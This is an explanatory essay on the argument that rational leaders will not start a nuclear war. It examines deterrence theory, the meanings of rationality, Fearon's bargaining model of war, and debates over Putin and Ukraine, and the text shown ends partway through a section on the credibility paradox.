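# Nuclear war and the assumption that leaders are rational

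## What is the argument that rational leaders will not start a nuclear war?

The argument is that rational leaders will not start a nuclear war because it would ruin them, and rational people do not ruin themselves. Strategists have developed versions of this argument since the late 1940s, and commentators returned to it in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons there.

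Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that these states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and Russia and the United States held about 83 per cent of these. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. New START, the last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

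### The basic ideas

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist and best-known advocate of nuclear reassurance, distinguished it from defence in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). For him, defence makes an attack fail, while deterrence leaves the country open to attack but threatens to punish the attacker so badly that the gains vanish. France built the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortresses, for defence. A submarine armed with nuclear missiles cannot stop an attack, but it can deter one by threatening retaliation.

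A state can punish a nuclear attack only if some of its forces survive. Retaliation by those forces is called a second strike, and a state capable of one can retaliate even after a well-executed surprise attack. Around 1980 some Americans worried that Soviet missiles could soon destroy most of America's land-based missiles. Waltz replied that thousands of warheads would remain at sea and thousands of bombs in the air. When both sides have second-strike forces large enough to destroy the other, neither can save itself by shooting first, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for much of the 1960s, said it required the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half to two-thirds of Soviet industry. Waltz thought such figures absurdly high and asked what would be left of Israel without Tel Aviv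 and Haifa.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, as when a border clash grows into an air war. A nuclear war would most likely start this way, from a smaller fight. One step might be limited nuclear use, in which a country uses only a few weapons, or low-yield ones, in the hope of avoiding all-out nuclear war.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the reassurance argument runs like this:

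1. The leaders of nuclear-armed states are rational.
2. Starting a nuclear war would be ruinous for the state that started it, because its adversary could retaliate.
3. A rational leader does not do what would be ruinous.
4. A nuclear war starts only if some leader decides to start it.
5. Therefore, nuclear war will not happen.

In conversation, people usually state only that leaders are rational and that nuclear war is ruinous, and leave the rest of the argument unstated. The easiest assumption to doubt is that every nuclear war begins with a leader's decision, since an accidental or unauthorised launch involves no such decision. In his lecture slides *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard nuclear-security specialist Matthew Bunn (2026) grants that deterrence makes a rational decision to begin a nuclear war "hard to imagine", then turns to unintended escalation, miscalculation in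 the heat of the moment, accidents, unauthorised use and decisions based on wrong information. Zagare recounts in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that once academic theorists had concluded that nuclear rivals would hardly ever fight on purpose, they came to regard accidental war as the gravest remaining threat.

That a rational leader does not do what would be ruinous sounds like a truism. Whether it is one depends on what "rational" means.

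### Three meanings of "rational"

An instrumentally rational leader chooses the means that best serve their aims, given their beliefs, whatever those aims are. A procedurally rational leader forms beliefs and weighs options carefully and without systematic error. A reasonable leader has moderate aims and is willing to accept a tolerable compromise.

A leader can be rational in one sense but not in another. A ruler who wants above all to wipe out a neighbouring people might gather excellent intelligence and pick the most effective method. The ruler's reasoning would be sound, but nobody would call the ruler reasonable. A mild president who wants only quiet borders might believe that a first strike would destroy every enemy missile, because the generals said so and nobody in the room dared to object. Given that belief, the strike might even be a sensible way to get quiet borders. The president's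 aims and choice of means are fine, but the president was wrong to accept the generals' claim when nobody dared to challenge it.

The usual evidence that leaders are rational is that they rose to the top of large states, outlasted their rivals and seem to know what they are doing. This is evidence of instrumental rationality, but an instrumentally rational leader can still start a ruinous war. To hold back, a leader must see that the war would be ruinous, which takes some procedural rationality, and must also care more about avoiding ruin than about whatever the war might win, which depends on the leader's aims. *The Logic of Nuclear Deterrence* (Ogilvie-White, 2020), a paper for the United Nations disarmament research institute, reports this objection from critics, who note that deterrence works only if all parties want to survive and fails against one that values its enemy's destruction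 above everything else.

So each line of the argument can look true while the word "rational" changes its meaning from one line to the next. *Nuclear Weapons and Putin's 'Holy War'* (2022), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives an example from the debate about Ukraine. It points out that most arguments that Russia would gain nothing from nuclear use assume, without saying so, that Vladimir Putin assesses the costs adequately and that he seeks security, stability and development. Adequate assessment is procedural rationality, and a preference for security, stability and development is close to reasonableness, but neither follows from his being good at getting what he wants.

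The argument does not require leaders to be fully reasonable. A leader who rejects every compromise and wants to take over half a continent may still want to survive, and that is enough for a threat to work. According to Ogilvie-White, most proponents hold that even leaders of questionable judgement respond to nuclear threats because they ultimately want to survive. A chapter on rationality from Chatham House, the London policy institute, gives a more demanding core assumption, which is that leaders can rank their preferences rationally, act on that ranking, and grow more cautious the closer they come to the brink, so that their opponents can predict them even in a crisis.

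### Why a doubtful threat is enough

The reassurance argument is stronger than all this slipperiness suggests, and a small calculation shows why. Let *G* be what an attacker gains if nobody retaliates, *L* what the attacker loses if somebody does, and *p* the probability that the attacker assigns to retaliation. Count the result of not attacking as zero. The expected value of attacking is then (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, and attacking pays only if

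*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

In an invented example, an attacker gains 100 if the other side does not retaliate and loses 10,000 if it does. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 100 / 10,100, or just under 1 per cent. An attacker who puts that chance at 5 per cent can expect 95 in gains against 500 in losses, and does much better by not attacking.

Before launching a nuclear attack, a country has to be about 99 per cent sure that its victim will not retaliate. This largely answers the familiar worry that the victim might not, since retaliation would bring nothing back. As Waltz put it, "Uncertainty of response, not certainty, is required for deterrence". He contrasted this with conventional war, in which a country can sensibly attack when it thinks success is probable. The formula gives both results. If a country would lose 100 from a failed conventional attack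 and gain 100 from a successful one, attacking is worthwhile whenever success is more likely than failure. If the loss from failure rises to 10,000, success has to be almost certain.

Large mistakes about the stakes do not change much either. A leader who overrates the gain fivefold and underrates the loss by half will still hold back unless the chance of retaliation seems to be below about 9 per cent. Waltz similarly argued, without numbers, that leaders need not estimate the opposing forces closely when a few surviving warheads would be a catastrophe. The argument therefore makes only modest demands on a leader's procedural rationality, since a nuclear threat will stop most leaders even if they are vain, badly briefed and poor at arithmetic.

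The argument fails if a leader mistakes a low *p*, the chance of retaliation, for zero. A leader who sees a 5 per cent chance as no chance will attack, and Chatham House's chapter lists treating unlikely events as impossible among the common human errors about probability. Waltz answered that military advisers cannot honestly encourage this mistake. In 1962 the American Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee destroying the rest. That promise would not satisfy a leader who needs near-certainty, though Waltz's answer depends on advisers being as candid as these were.

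The zero in the calculation means that a leader who holds back loses nothing. Zagare complains that classical deterrence theorists tend to overlook how much the status quo is worth to each side. Suppose a war is going badly or the regime is about to fall, so that holding back means a certain loss of 1,000. If the other numbers stay the same, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of retaliation is less than about 11 per cent.

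The strategist Albert Wohlstetter imagined Soviet leaders who faced a disastrous defeat abroad or a spreading revolt at home and judged that not striking was the greater risk. Waltz dismissed this scenario. He argued that a nuclear strike on an adversary that can strike back would not save any regime. He also doubted that things would get so bad, because every other state has the strongest reasons not to drive a nuclear power to desperation. His first argument seems right about an all-out attack. The second requires several governments to see the danger in time, which assumes much more than one leader's wish to survive.

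### Who has held it

Waltz's best-known statement of the conclusion is in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988): "The probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero." He thought that leaders who have to ask whether they will lose two cities or ten stop thinking about running risks and start worrying about how to avoid them. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), he called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace". He did not offer a guarantee, and had written in 1981 that "No one can say that nuclear weapons will never be used". His claim was about major war, and nuclear powers could still fight each other where little was at stake.

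Waltz also denied that nuclear peace depends on rulers being rational, which most people take to be the argument's central premise. He thought it depends on "their aversion to running catastrophic risks". Rulers need only be sensitive to costs, and he thought that even the standard examples of madmen were. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered his own people but stopped goading Britain once British troops seemed likely to come, and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya kept his clashes with Egypt in 1977 from escalating. Scott Sagan, in *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a long debate with Waltz, observes that Waltz elsewhere allowed that one could call this sensitivity an assumption of rationality "for convenience". The dispute is therefore partly about words. But Waltz was making a claim about what rulers want, which is to go on having a country to rule, and that could be true of nearly all of them and false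 of one.

Waltz himself considered the obvious test case, Hitler. He believed that nuclear weapons would have deterred Hitler in 1939, but conceded it is easy to believe that in 1945 Hitler would have fired them at the advancing Allies whatever the consequences for Germany. For reassurance, Waltz relied on how other people would act. He argued that subordinates stop obeying a beaten ruler, as Hitler's apparently did when they ignored his order early in 1945 to begin gas warfare, and that no enemy would press a nuclear-armed country to final defeat.

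Other writers have been blunter. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, which disputes that the weapons kept the peace, Mueller quotes the defence analyst Edward Luttwak, who credited "rational minds" with drawing a durable peace out of nuclear terror. He also quotes Robert Art and Waltz, who called the probability of war between America and Russia "practically nil". Sagan quotes Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker, who wrote that the chance of a conflict between two states turning nuclear falls to zero once all nations have the weapons.

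Recent versions of the argument are more qualified. In *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, D'Ambruoso (2023) argues that nuclear war is always possible but highly unlikely, because everyone can foresee how terrible it would be. He calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine reckless, but counts its conduct since then as evidence of restraint because it has avoided openly attacking any NATO country, even to cut the Ukrainian army's supply lines at their source. He considers North Korea provocative but not suicidal.

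Most of the arguments in 2022 concerned the narrower question of whether Putin would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The TIME article *Will it go nuclear?* (2023) reports that pundits were calling his threats "irrational" on the ground that no rational leader could order a nuclear strike on another state. Two RAND analysts, Raphael Cohen and Gian Gentile, made the fullest case in *Why Putin's Nuclear Gambit Is a Huge Mistake* (2022). They argued that Ukrainian forces were too dispersed to make good targets, that fallout might kill Russians, and that bombing cities rarely breaks a population's will. The United States had also promised "catastrophic consequences", and Russia's remaining friends were already distancing themselves. Even a successful strike would hurt Russia in the long run, they argued, because frightened neighbours would build nuclear weapons of their own. If the strike failed,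 the West would stop fearing Putin's arsenal, and he would lose his last source of leverage.

These are good reasons, but they are ordinary ones and less robust than Waltz's argument. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Cohen and Gentile themselves considered an American nuclear response unlikely. If the expected punishment is sanctions and conventional strikes, the loss in the calculation might be 500 instead of 10,000, which raises the threshold from 1 per cent to about 17. At that level, the decision depends heavily on how well the leader judges the odds and how much the leader wants the prize.

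Those who made this argument were not sure that Putin himself was rational. In *Would Putin Roll the Nuclear Dice?* (2022), Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, weighed the risks that nuclear use would carry for Moscow, but he hoped that rationality would prevail among senior Russian leaders less obsessed with Ukraine than Putin might be. Cohen and Gentile saw a "nontrivial possibility" that Putin was not entirely rational. They cited the war as evidence, since anyone weighing costs and benefits before February 2022 would probably have concluded that invading Ukraine made no strategic sense for Russia.

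The objection from conflict generalizes that doubt. Nuclear use becomes a real possibility only when states are already in a conflict, and the conflict is itself a reason to doubt that the parties are reasonable. The argument that rational leaders will not start a nuclear war therefore relies on leaders' good sense in the situations that give most reason to question it, unless rational leaders also have reasons to fight, as the bargaining theory of war maintains.

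## If leaders are reasonable, why do they end up in wars?

The leaders who end up deciding about nuclear weapons are the ones whose disputes have gone badly, so they are not a random sample of leaders. According to the objection from conflict, people who take comfort in the rationality of leaders overlook this, like an insurer who judges the drivers in a pile-up by the skill of drivers in general. Most rivals settle their disputes or live with them, so when two states come close to war, that is evidence about who is leading them.

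We could learn a lot about two leaders from the fact that their states are in a crisis, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of rival states, and in 900 of them both leaders are reasonable, and so willing to compromise. In a given year, 1 per cent of these pairs get into a grave crisis, compared with 10 per cent of the 100 pairs in which at least one leader is unreasonable. That makes 9 crises between reasonable leaders and 10 involving an unreasonable one. Both leaders are reasonable in 90 per cent of all the pairs, but in only 9 of the 19 pairs in crisis, or about 47 per cent.

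This is an application of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The result depends heavily on how much more often unreasonable leaders get into crises. If the ratio is ten to one, the probability that the leaders are reasonable falls from 90 per cent to 47. If it is two to one, the probability falls only to 82, and if both kinds of pair get into crises equally often, it stays at 90.

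The same reasoning applies to each further step. Suppose that reasonable pairs let one crisis in ten turn into a war and other pairs let three in ten. Then only about 23 per cent of the pairs that go to war are reasonable, compared with 54 per cent of the pairs that settle their crisis peacefully. The second figure is slightly higher than the share among all pairs in a crisis, so a peaceful settlement is weak evidence that the leaders are reasonable.

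A crisis is stronger evidence that at least one of the two leaders is unreasonable than that a particular one is. If each leader independently has a 95 per cent chance of being reasonable, both leaders are reasonable in about 90 per cent of pairs, and a given leader in a crisis is still reasonable about 73 per cent of the time. The president of an invaded country, for example, may have done nothing worse than refuse to surrender. But even if only one leader is unreasonable, the danger of nuclear war remains serious if that leader has nuclear weapons.

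### Why war is a puzzle for rational leaders

Nobody knows the real ratio, and to guess at it we need to know why reasonable leaders would go to war at all. The standard answer comes from the American political scientist James Fearon. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sorts explanations of war into three kinds. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs. They may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or they may weigh the costs and risks properly, on behalf of the whole state, and fight anyway. The paper is about the third kind, and it begins by showing how odd it is for such leaders to fight.

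Suppose that states A and B are disputing something worth 1 in total, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. The war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. On average, then, A gets *p* − *a* from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *b*. Now let them settle instead, with a share *x* for A and 1 − *x* for B. A prefers the settlement if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as saying that *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer any settlement for which

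*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

These settlements make up the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the war, so as long as fighting costs the two sides something, there is always a deal that both prefer to war. In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

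Given this result, the usual explanations of war look weak. Two governments can both think a war is worth fighting and still prefer a deal, so that belief doesn't explain why they fought. No world government stops them from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they would choose the more destructive way to settle their dispute. So far, Fearon's argument supports the objection from conflict, because if a better deal is always available, leaders who end up at war seem to have blundered.

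The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, so that they like a certain half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. It also assumes that the prize can be divided. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain much, although people often say that wars happen because a throne or a holy city cannot be shared. States can pay each other, trade concessions on other matters, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Nobody in 1870 proposed that two rival princes take turns as king of Spain, although the quarrel over that throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon attributes this to convention and domestic politics rather than to anything in the nature of a throne.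 This is only a partial defence of the leaders, because a government whose supporters forbid it to divide the land cannot accept a tolerable compromise, and its opponents will have trouble telling it from an unreasonable government.

### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon thought two explanations did work. One begins with the fact that states know things about themselves that their rivals do not.

If two parties dividing $100 are each certain of winning a fight, each values fighting at $80, and no division can satisfy both. Rational leaders might disagree about who would win because one side knows something about its troops, plans or allies that the other does not. Sharing that information could resolve the disagreement, but each side also wants a good deal, so a weak state gains by exaggerating its strength. A state with a clever plan of attack would also spoil the plan by revealing it.

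In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how good their own untested army had become. They repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians thought that Japan would not dare to attack and refused to concede anything important. Telling the Russians about these advantages would not have helped Japan, because the Russians had no reason to believe it and could have prepared for an attack if they did.

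In July 1914, governments did not know how willing their rivals were to fight. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. This was true, but the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing. The German chancellor hid how firmly Germany was backing Austria because he did not want to look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may have warned Germany too late as a result.

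A war can start this way even if both sides agree on each other's chances of winning. Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and that A would win a war over it with probability 0.6 but suffer losses worth 10 in the fighting. Fighting is then worth 50 to A. B's losses would be either 10 or 40. B knows which, but A knows only that the two are equally likely. A moves first and demands a share of the prize, perhaps by seizing it, and B then accepts or fights. If B's losses would be 10, fighting is worth 30 to B, so B will accept any demand up to 70. If they would be 40, fighting is worth nothing to B, so B will give up the whole prize to avoid it.

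| A's demand | If B's cost is 40 | If B's cost is 10 | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | B accepts, A gets 70 | B accepts, A gets 70 | 70 |
| 100 | B accepts, A gets 100 | B fights, A gets 50 | 75 |

Demanding 70 carries no risk of war. Demanding 100 brings a 50 per cent chance of war but is worth 5 more on average, so a rational A demands 100. Any demand between 70 and 100 carries the same risk for a smaller reward. If war comes, both sides will wish they had split the prize 60–40, which would have left each of them 10 better off.

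B cannot avoid this by telling A its true cost. If B's cost is 40, it gains 30 by persuading A that its cost is 10, so it will claim a cost of 10 whether or not that is true, and A will ignore the claim. A also cannot plan to back down when B refuses, because then B would refuse every time.

According to Fearon, a state can persuade a rival by doing something that a bluffing state would be reluctant to do, such as mobilizing troops or making a public promise that would be humiliating to break. These actions are convincing partly because they make war more likely. A rational government may therefore risk war to show that it means what it says. This is a serious reply to the objection from conflict, because it implies that a grave crisis is one way sensible governments learn what their rivals will fight for.

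### Should rational leaders disagree at all?

Some game theorists would say that Fearon's rational leaders are too stubborn. John Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information should reach the same beliefs, an assumption now called common priors. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two such people cannot keep disagreeing about a probability if they know each other to be rational and each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on. Each has to treat the other's estimate as evidence. By this standard, the Russians in 1904 should have taken Japan's firmness as a sign that the Japanese knew something they didn't, and reconsidered their own chances.

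Fearon accepts the principle but says it fits the historical record badly. If secrets about military strength often mattered, diplomatic archives should contain examples of leaders reasoning that a stubborn opponent must be stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case in any crisis. He concludes that leaders may disagree about who would win less because of secrets than because war is too complicated for them to work out. That is a failure of procedural rationality, so it partly supports the objection.

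The problem does not affect the example with the prize of 100. A and B agree about the odds of victory there, and A's estimate of B's cost is as good as A's information allows. Fearon adds that leaders very often do revise their views about whether an opponent is willing to fight. His explanation therefore works much better for wars that begin because one side misjudges the other's resolve than for wars that both sides expect to win.

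### Deals that nobody can enforce

Fearon's other explanation is that states cannot trust each other to keep an agreement, because no court or police force will enforce it. Two states may therefore fight even if they know everything about each other and agree on a fair division.

A large advantage in striking first can leave no peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to attacking. Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and that war would lose each side the equivalent of 10. A would win 80 per cent of the time if it attacked first, and B would win 60 per cent of the time if it did. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 70, and B only if it gets at least 50. Together they need 120, which is more than the whole prize, so any division gives at least one of them a reason to attack. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but cannot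 turn their backs on each other. He doubts that the problem has often been this extreme. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, they did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks that first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes every other problem harder to solve.

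Fearon thinks preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, is more common. Suppose that a prize yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and that war costs each side 10. B, the declining state, has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war against A today but would have only a 20 per cent chance next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 70 per cent of 200, less 10, which is 130. If it waits, A will be strong enough next year to leave it only 10. Even if A gives B the whole prize this year, B ends up with 110, so it attacks. Both would prefer an agreement that gave B 70 in each year, but A cannot bind itself to be generous once it is strong. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion or think its rival especially greedy.

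In 1914, Germany's leaders were watching Russian power grow, which gave them a motive to fight before Russia became stronger. Russia could have promised to show restraint towards Austria in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed that it would keep the promise once it was stronger. Finland faced a related problem in 1939, when Stalin wanted some small islands that he seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands themselves were not worth a war, but the Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

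These arguments show that reasonable leaders can get into wars, but not how often they do. Fearon's cases are illustrations, and he grants that secrets and the lack of a world government are always present, so they cannot by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. He also says that irrationality and bad domestic politics are doubtless important causes of war. The ratio in the Bayesian calculation must be lower than it would be if reasonable leaders never fought, but nobody knows how much lower.

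### Rational leaders with unreasonable aims

The leaders in Fearon's model want territory or influence and see fighting only as a loss. Some real leaders want things that make compromise harder to accept. In the example with the prize of 100, fighting was worth 30 to B when its losses from fighting were 10. Suppose B's leader also thinks yielding to a threat is a disgrace, and values avoiding that disgrace at 50. B will now settle only for 80 or more and A still wants at least 50, so no bargaining range is left, even though B's leader has not miscalculated. Honour has this effect, and so do sacred values, which people refuse to trade for any amount of ordinary goods.

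In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) cites suicide bombers as a reminder that people do not always value their lives above their ideals. She also points out that many leaders of new nuclear powers run personal regimes, in which few institutions limit how much the leader's psychology affects the state's decisions. However, suicide bombers seldom govern countries, and the long climb to power probably weeds out most people who are indifferent to their own survival.

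A leader who cares deeply about personal survival can also be dangerous. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, one estimate was that Saddam Hussein would prudently concentrate on repaying the huge debts from his war with Iran. He did worry about the debts, but as Foreign Affairs' *Unpredictable Dictators* (2023) recounts, he thought that seizing Kuwait's oil was the only way to repay them and preserve his regime. Fearon set cases like this aside because the leader's interests differ from the state's, but he considered them very important in practice.

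In a lecture at Stanford University, *Escalation, Red Lines, Risk and the Russo-Ukraine War*, the British historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman (2024) called Vladimir Putin a "strategic fanatic", but added that he did not mean crazy or irrational. Putin puts off hard decisions, has at times been pragmatic, and chooses means that fit his ends. But "being rational is not the same as being sensible or reasonable", and Freedman finds Putin unreasonable in his fixation with Ukraine, which Putin thinks should be subservient to Russia. In 2013 Ukraine had the most pro-Russian president it was ever likely to get. Putin then made one disastrous error after another because he was determined to control the country, and he responded to each with something more extreme. Freedman believes Putin would rather keep the war going than admit that he has failed.

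Freedman considers nuclear use by far the least compelling of Putin's options, even though this case seems to fit the objection from conflict very well. Like Cohen and Gentile, he mentions fallout and the alarm of Russia's friends, and he adds that Russia would still have to decide what to do with Ukraine after a strike. He accepts that failure carries personal risks for Putin, but he does not think it follows that Putin would make a decision with incalculable consequences because he felt threatened or had run out of ideas.

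If Freedman is right, the unreasonableness that starts wars is different from the kind that would start a nuclear war. The original Bayesian example, which had 10 crises involving an unreasonable leader, can be adjusted for this. Suppose one in ten of the unreasonable pairs includes a leader who would accept national ruin, and these pairs get into crises as often as the other unreasonable ones. Then 1 crisis in 19, or about 5 per cent, involves such a leader. That is much less alarming than the 53 per cent of crises that involve an unreasonable leader of some kind, but it is five times the rate among all 1,000 pairs, and 5 per cent is a lot when the outcome is a nuclear war.

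### Mearsheimer and Rosato's defence

The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato reject the idea that wars show leaders to be irrational. In *How States Think* (2023), they argue that most states are rational most of the time. They define leaders as rational if they rely on a credible theory of how international politics works, and a state as rational if its policy results from a vigorous and uninhibited debate among the people who matter. Their definition does not depend on whether the policy succeeds, and it sets almost no conditions on a state's aims, except that the state must put its own survival first.

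This is mostly a definition of procedural rationality with a wish to survive added, so it is close to what the reassurance argument requires of leaders. The two authors chose hard cases to test it on. In *Thinking Like a State* (2023), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs* with the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, they say they examined ten decisions often cited as irrational, including Germany's conduct in July 1914 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. They found credible theories and real deliberation in all ten. Mearsheimer also regards the invasion of Ukraine as rational. In an interview with Anatol Lieven, published as *John Mearsheimer* (2024), he calls it a preventive war against NATO expansion, launched after diplomacy had failed. *Orthodoxy, Empire and Security*, an academic article on the invasion, agrees that Russia wanted to fight while the balance of power was favourable, but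 argues that Putin feared a future attack by Ukraine, not NATO.

Critics mainly object that almost any decision could pass this test. Gluck (2023), in *What Makes a State Rational?*, argues that the case studies are too short to show that anyone deliberated. President Johnson's advisers met to discuss Vietnam, but that does not show that they debated it. He writes that the book's account of the decision to invade Ukraine relies on a fifteen-year-old memorandum about Russian opposition to Ukraine's joining NATO and on a claim by Russia's own foreign minister that officials had worked together. Yarhi-Milo points to the televised meeting of Putin's Security Council three days before the invasion, at which every member agreed with Putin. She cannot see how this counts as deliberation when the American decision to invade Iraq, which involved real arguments between officials, does not.

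She also doubts that debate makes a group rational. In experiments by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and his colleagues, groups were as biased as individuals when making foreign-policy decisions. Mearsheimer and Rosato answer that people filling in surveys for a small reward tell us little about leaders making life-and-death decisions, and that political psychologists have not shown that such biases affected decisions even in their favourite historical cases. They have a point about the experiments. On Ukraine I find the critics more convincing, though outsiders know very little about how Putin made the decision.

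Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato are entirely right, their argument offers limited comfort, because they themselves write that "rationality is no guarantee of peace". They count Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as a rational decision, though it led to the country's ruin within four years. They also identify four decisions that were not rational. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, two of these are the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States, a nuclear power with many institutions, made both decisions.

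### The dilemma

Defenders of the reassurance argument can answer the objection from conflict in two ways, but both weaken their argument. They can accept that wars and crises are evidence of unreasonable leaders, but then the premise that leaders are rational is least secure in a crisis, when it matters most. Or they can insist, with Fearon or with Mearsheimer and Rosato, that rational leaders fight too, which protects the premise but makes it less reassuring.

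Suppose, in the invented example, that secrets and broken promises are a bigger problem than the first calculation assumed, so each pair of reasonable leaders has a 5 per cent chance of a crisis each year instead of 1 per cent. The share of crises in which both leaders are reasonable rises from 47 to 82 per cent, but the total among the 1,000 pairs also rises, from 19 crises a year to 55.

Mearsheimer himself is not reassured. He told Lieven that Putin is a first-grade strategic thinker. He also said he believes Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO entered the war and Russia seemed to be losing. He sees a real possibility that a war between China and the United States would escalate, and says he does not sleep well knowing about these risks.

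### When war costs more than the prize

There is a good reply to the second half of the dilemma. Rational leaders fight in Fearon's model because war is fairly cheap compared with what they stand to win or lose. Fearon proves that B fights only if

*b* < *x* − *p*

B fights only if war would cost it less than the difference between what A demands and what A could expect to win by fighting. A cannot demand more than the whole prize, so in the example B fights only if its cost is below 40. If a nuclear war would cost B 10,000, B will give up the whole prize rather than fight. A also becomes more careful. It gambled on demanding 100 because war would cost it only 10, but once its own cost rises above 20, the safe demand of 70 is better.

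Fearon's other mechanism fails in the same way. The advantage of striking first cannot be worth more than the prize, so it cannot outweigh a cost many times larger. In the preventive war example, the declining state would attack a generous rival only if the war cost it less than 40. When war would cost each side more than everything in dispute, no rational leader in these models starts one on purpose, whatever they believe about the other side. A defender of the reassurance argument can therefore agree that rational leaders fight conventional wars but deny that this is much evidence about nuclear ones.

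I think this reply succeeds against the idea that ordinary wars show how rational leaders would come to choose an all-out nuclear war.

 

This argument, however, applies only to wars that somebody chooses, not to wars that result from a risk both sides raised and neither controlled. It does not rule out a conventional war between nuclear powers, where the prize may well be worth more than the losses, and leaders who start such a war will have to make decisions about nuclear weapons while fighting it. It also does not cover a nuclear strike on a country that cannot retaliate in kind.

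Whether a leader chooses war also depends on what the leader wants. Fearon measures the cost of war against the value of the prize, so any cost can be relatively small for a leader who values the prize enough. With a 40 per cent chance of winning and a cost of 10,000, B would fight rather than give up everything if its leader valued the prize at more than 25,000. Almost no one would value a province that highly, but a leader who expects to lose power and then be killed, or who considers the land holy, might. The objection from conflict was about such leaders.

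The arithmetic also implies that if B would always rather yield than fight a nuclear war, and A knows it, A can demand the whole prize and get it. But nuclear powers do not hand over whatever their nuclear rivals demand, so those rivals must think the other side might fight, even though fighting would be the worse choice.

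## Does deterrence also need leaders who might act irrationally?

Nuclear deterrence seems to need leaders who might act irrationally, because retaliating does the victim no good. The threat of retaliation is meant to prevent an attack, but the victim has to decide whether to carry it out only after the attack has happened. A purely rational victim would then hold back, and a rational attacker who knew this would have no retaliation to fear.

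Strategists treat this as a problem of credibility, the degree to which the other side believes that a threat would be carried out.

### The credibility paradox

Suppose that two states can destroy each other, and one of them is thinking of using a single nuclear weapon on the other's largest air base. The attacker moves first, and the victim then decides whether to retaliate. With invented numbers, the game tree looks like this:

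- The attacker does nothing, and both sides get 0.
- The attacker strikes, and then
  - the victim does not retaliate: the attacker gains 100 and the victim loses 1,000; or
  - the victim retaliates, the attacker fires back, and each side loses 10,000.

Game theorists solve such a game backwards, starting with the last decision. Once the base is gone, the victim can accept a loss of 1,000 or raise it to 10,000 by retaliating, so a rational victim does not retaliate. The attacker foresees this and expects to gain 100 by striking and nothing by holding back, so it strikes, even though the victim could have destroyed it.

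In another solution, the victim plans to retaliate, so the attacker doesn't attack. Neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, which makes this a Nash equilibrium, the usual standard of rational play. But the victim loses nothing by this plan only because it never has to carry it out. The solution fails a stricter standard, proposed by the German economist Reinhard Selten in 1975, which requires players to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points they never reach.

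Zagare argues that classical deterrence theorists avoid the problem only by contradicting themselves. They assume that leaders are rational when being deterred and irrational when deterring someone else. He quotes the political scientist Christopher Achen, who wrote that the theory "necessarily assumes that nations are not always self-interestedly rational".

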